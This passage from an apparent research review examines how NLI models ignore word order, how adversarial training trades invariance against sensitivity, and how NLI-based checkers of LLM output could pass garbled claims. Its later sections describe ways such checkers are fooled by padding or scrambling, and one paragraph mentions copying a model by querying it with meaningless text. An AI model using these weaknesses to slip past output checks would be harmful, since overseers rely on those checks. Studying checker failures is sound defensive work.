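| QQP (duplicate questions) | 87.7 | 77.1 | 91.1 | 91.2 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 83.9 | 72.9 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 84.3 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 94.2 |

Sensitivity to word order rose to between 1.5 and 2 times its earlier level, but accuracy on intact text barely changed. The largest gain, on RTE, was about three more correct pairs out of 277. Pham and colleagues take the results as evidence that more sensitivity improves performance, but the results fit better with the view that using word order helps little on these test sets. The researchers did not test MNLI.

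Earlier work on StructBERT, a version of BERT with extra pretraining on word and sentence order, also had mixed results. According to Pham and colleagues, this pretraining raised BERT-large's accuracy on RTE by 13 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 0.9.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues object that models with the extra step still score well above chance on shuffled text. They tried something similar, training BERT to tell intact Wikipedia sentences from shuffled ones and then using it in a question-answering system. The system still gave shuffled questions the same answers as intact ones. Evidently, what a model learns about valid sentences in one stage of training doesn't necessarily affect its answers after the next stage.

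A model trained to label shuffled text "invalid" may still ignore word order in a sentence it doesn't need for the task. In SWAG, which involves choosing the most likely ending for a short scene, shuffling the opening sentence had little effect on such a model. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that a model could choose the right ending 60% of the time without that sentence.

### Ignoring small changes and noticing large ones

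A model that reacts to every change in wording would be no more useful than one that reacts to none. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) define both faults. A model is too sensitive if a change to the input alters its label but not the correct label, and too invariant if the change alters the correct label but not the model's. They constructed pictures of very different things for which an image classifier gave exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories.

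"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes models' failure to respond to changes that should alter the label to the usual training loss, cross-entropy. This loss rewards a model for predicting the label but gives it no reason to use all the evidence, which could explain much of what happens in NLI. If "not" and a few matching words already make the right label almost certain, the model gains little in training from using word order too. Swapping subject and object, as in HANS, is a clearer test of excessive invariance than scrambling, because the swapped sentence still has a clear meaning and can require a different label.

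Training a model to ignore changes that don't affect the correct answer can make it more likely to miss changes that do. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed this for image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, and Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found the same on MNLI in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. Chen and colleagues trained models to keep their answer when synonyms replaced words, then searched for two kinds of error: synonym swaps that changed the model's answer, and antonym swaps that didn't. In one example, the premise says that employers are still driving. BERT kept its answer of entailment, with 99.5% probability, after "employers" became "employee" in the hypothesis.

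Their remedy uses both kinds of swap in training. It adds a penalty based on the distance *d* between the model's internal vectors for two inputs:

penalty = α *d*(*x*, *x*_syn) + β max(0, *m* − *d*(*x*, *x*_ant))

The first part pulls the synonym version towards the original. The second pushes the antonym version away until its distance is at least *m*. With *m* = 1, an antonym version at a distance of 0.3 adds 0.7β to the penalty.

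The table shows how often the search for each kind of error succeeded, in percent.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Synonym errors | Antonym errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| BERT, synonyms only | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| BERT, both | 84.0 | 26.7 | 35.5 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| RoBERTa, synonyms only | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa, both | 87.2 | 27.3 | 38.7 |

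Training on both synonym and antonym swaps reduced both kinds of error, but it removed far fewer synonym errors than training on synonym swaps alone. Some antonym swaps don't change the correct label, so the last column overstates the models' errors.

A model with an "invalid" label could wrongly reject text that is untidy but meaningful. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) tested two models on text with slang, emoji or added noise, changes meant to leave the meaning intact. Slang lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points, and training on a mixture of clean and altered text restored the accuracy that one of the models had lost to emoji and noise. The studies of the "invalid" label measured false alarms only on benchmark sentences, most of them carefully written, so the rate could be much higher for chat messages or language learners' writing.

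There is less evidence for LLMs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no benefit from prompts that included five examples with the nouns removed, but they asked for an ordinary label in those prompts and offered no way to reject the input.

### Where silent errors could matter

People now use NLI models to check what LLMs write. *CLATTER* (2025) reports that researchers mostly treat detecting made-up statements as an entailment task, with the source text as the premise and the LLM's claim as the hypothesis. SummaC, a checker for summaries, compares every sentence of the summary with every sentence of the source. It keeps the highest entailment score for each summary sentence and averages these scores, according to *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026). If a summary has two sentences with best scores of 0.90 and 0.85, it gets 0.875. A garbled summary sentence would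 therefore pass if the NLI model found enough matching words in just one source sentence.

Some of these checkers are closely related to the models in the scrambling experiments. *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026) evaluates biomedical abstracts with SummaC, MiniCheck and a version of AlignScore built on RoBERTa-base, the encoder used in most of Gupta and colleagues' tests. MiniCheck can at least label a garbled sentence "unsupported", but none of the three has a separate output for malformed text.

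Another kind of detector asks an LLM the same question many times and flags a claim if the answers disagree about it. The version in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) collects 25 answers and uses a model trained on MNLI to classify each one as entailing the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. If the claim were garbled and the MNLI model still labeled all 25 answers as entailing it, the detector would find no disagreement and would not flag the claim. *BiCon-Gate* (2026) uses NLI scores to help decide whether a fact-checking system replaces a claim with a rewritten version, so a mistake there would affect every later step.

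These risks are inferences from the NLI experiments, because none of these studies reports scrambling whole sentences. Tests of checkers usually insert fluent errors. Gharsallah and colleagues, for instance, changed the date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5. The nearest evidence comes from *ElementCheck* (2026), a fact checker that extracts pairs of related elements from a sentence. Shuffling the direction of up to half of the pairs lowered its accuracy by only about 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tested whether adding phrases with no factual content to a summary could raise its scores from checkers such as AlignScore and MiniCheck.

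Checkers can also be too sensitive. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) rewrote summaries in seven ways that kept their meaning, and the scores of all six checkers they tested changed to some extent. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply on paraphrased summaries of legal judgments. Training a checker to ignore paraphrasing would address this fault, but the synonym experiments suggest it could also make the checker miss real changes in meaning.

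Gupta and colleagues also mention a security risk. Earlier research had shown that an attacker can copy a BERT-type model by sending it meaningless text and training another model on its answers. A model that rejected such text would be harder to copy this way.

A separate filter could catch malformed text before it reaches a checker, but false alarms would be a problem if such text is rare. Suppose one input in 100 is scrambled, and the filter performs as well as Al-Negheimish and colleagues' model did on MNLI, catching 99% of scrambled inputs and wrongly flagging 1.4% of intact ones. Only about 42% of the inputs it flagged would be scrambled, so having someone review them would be safer than discarding them automatically.
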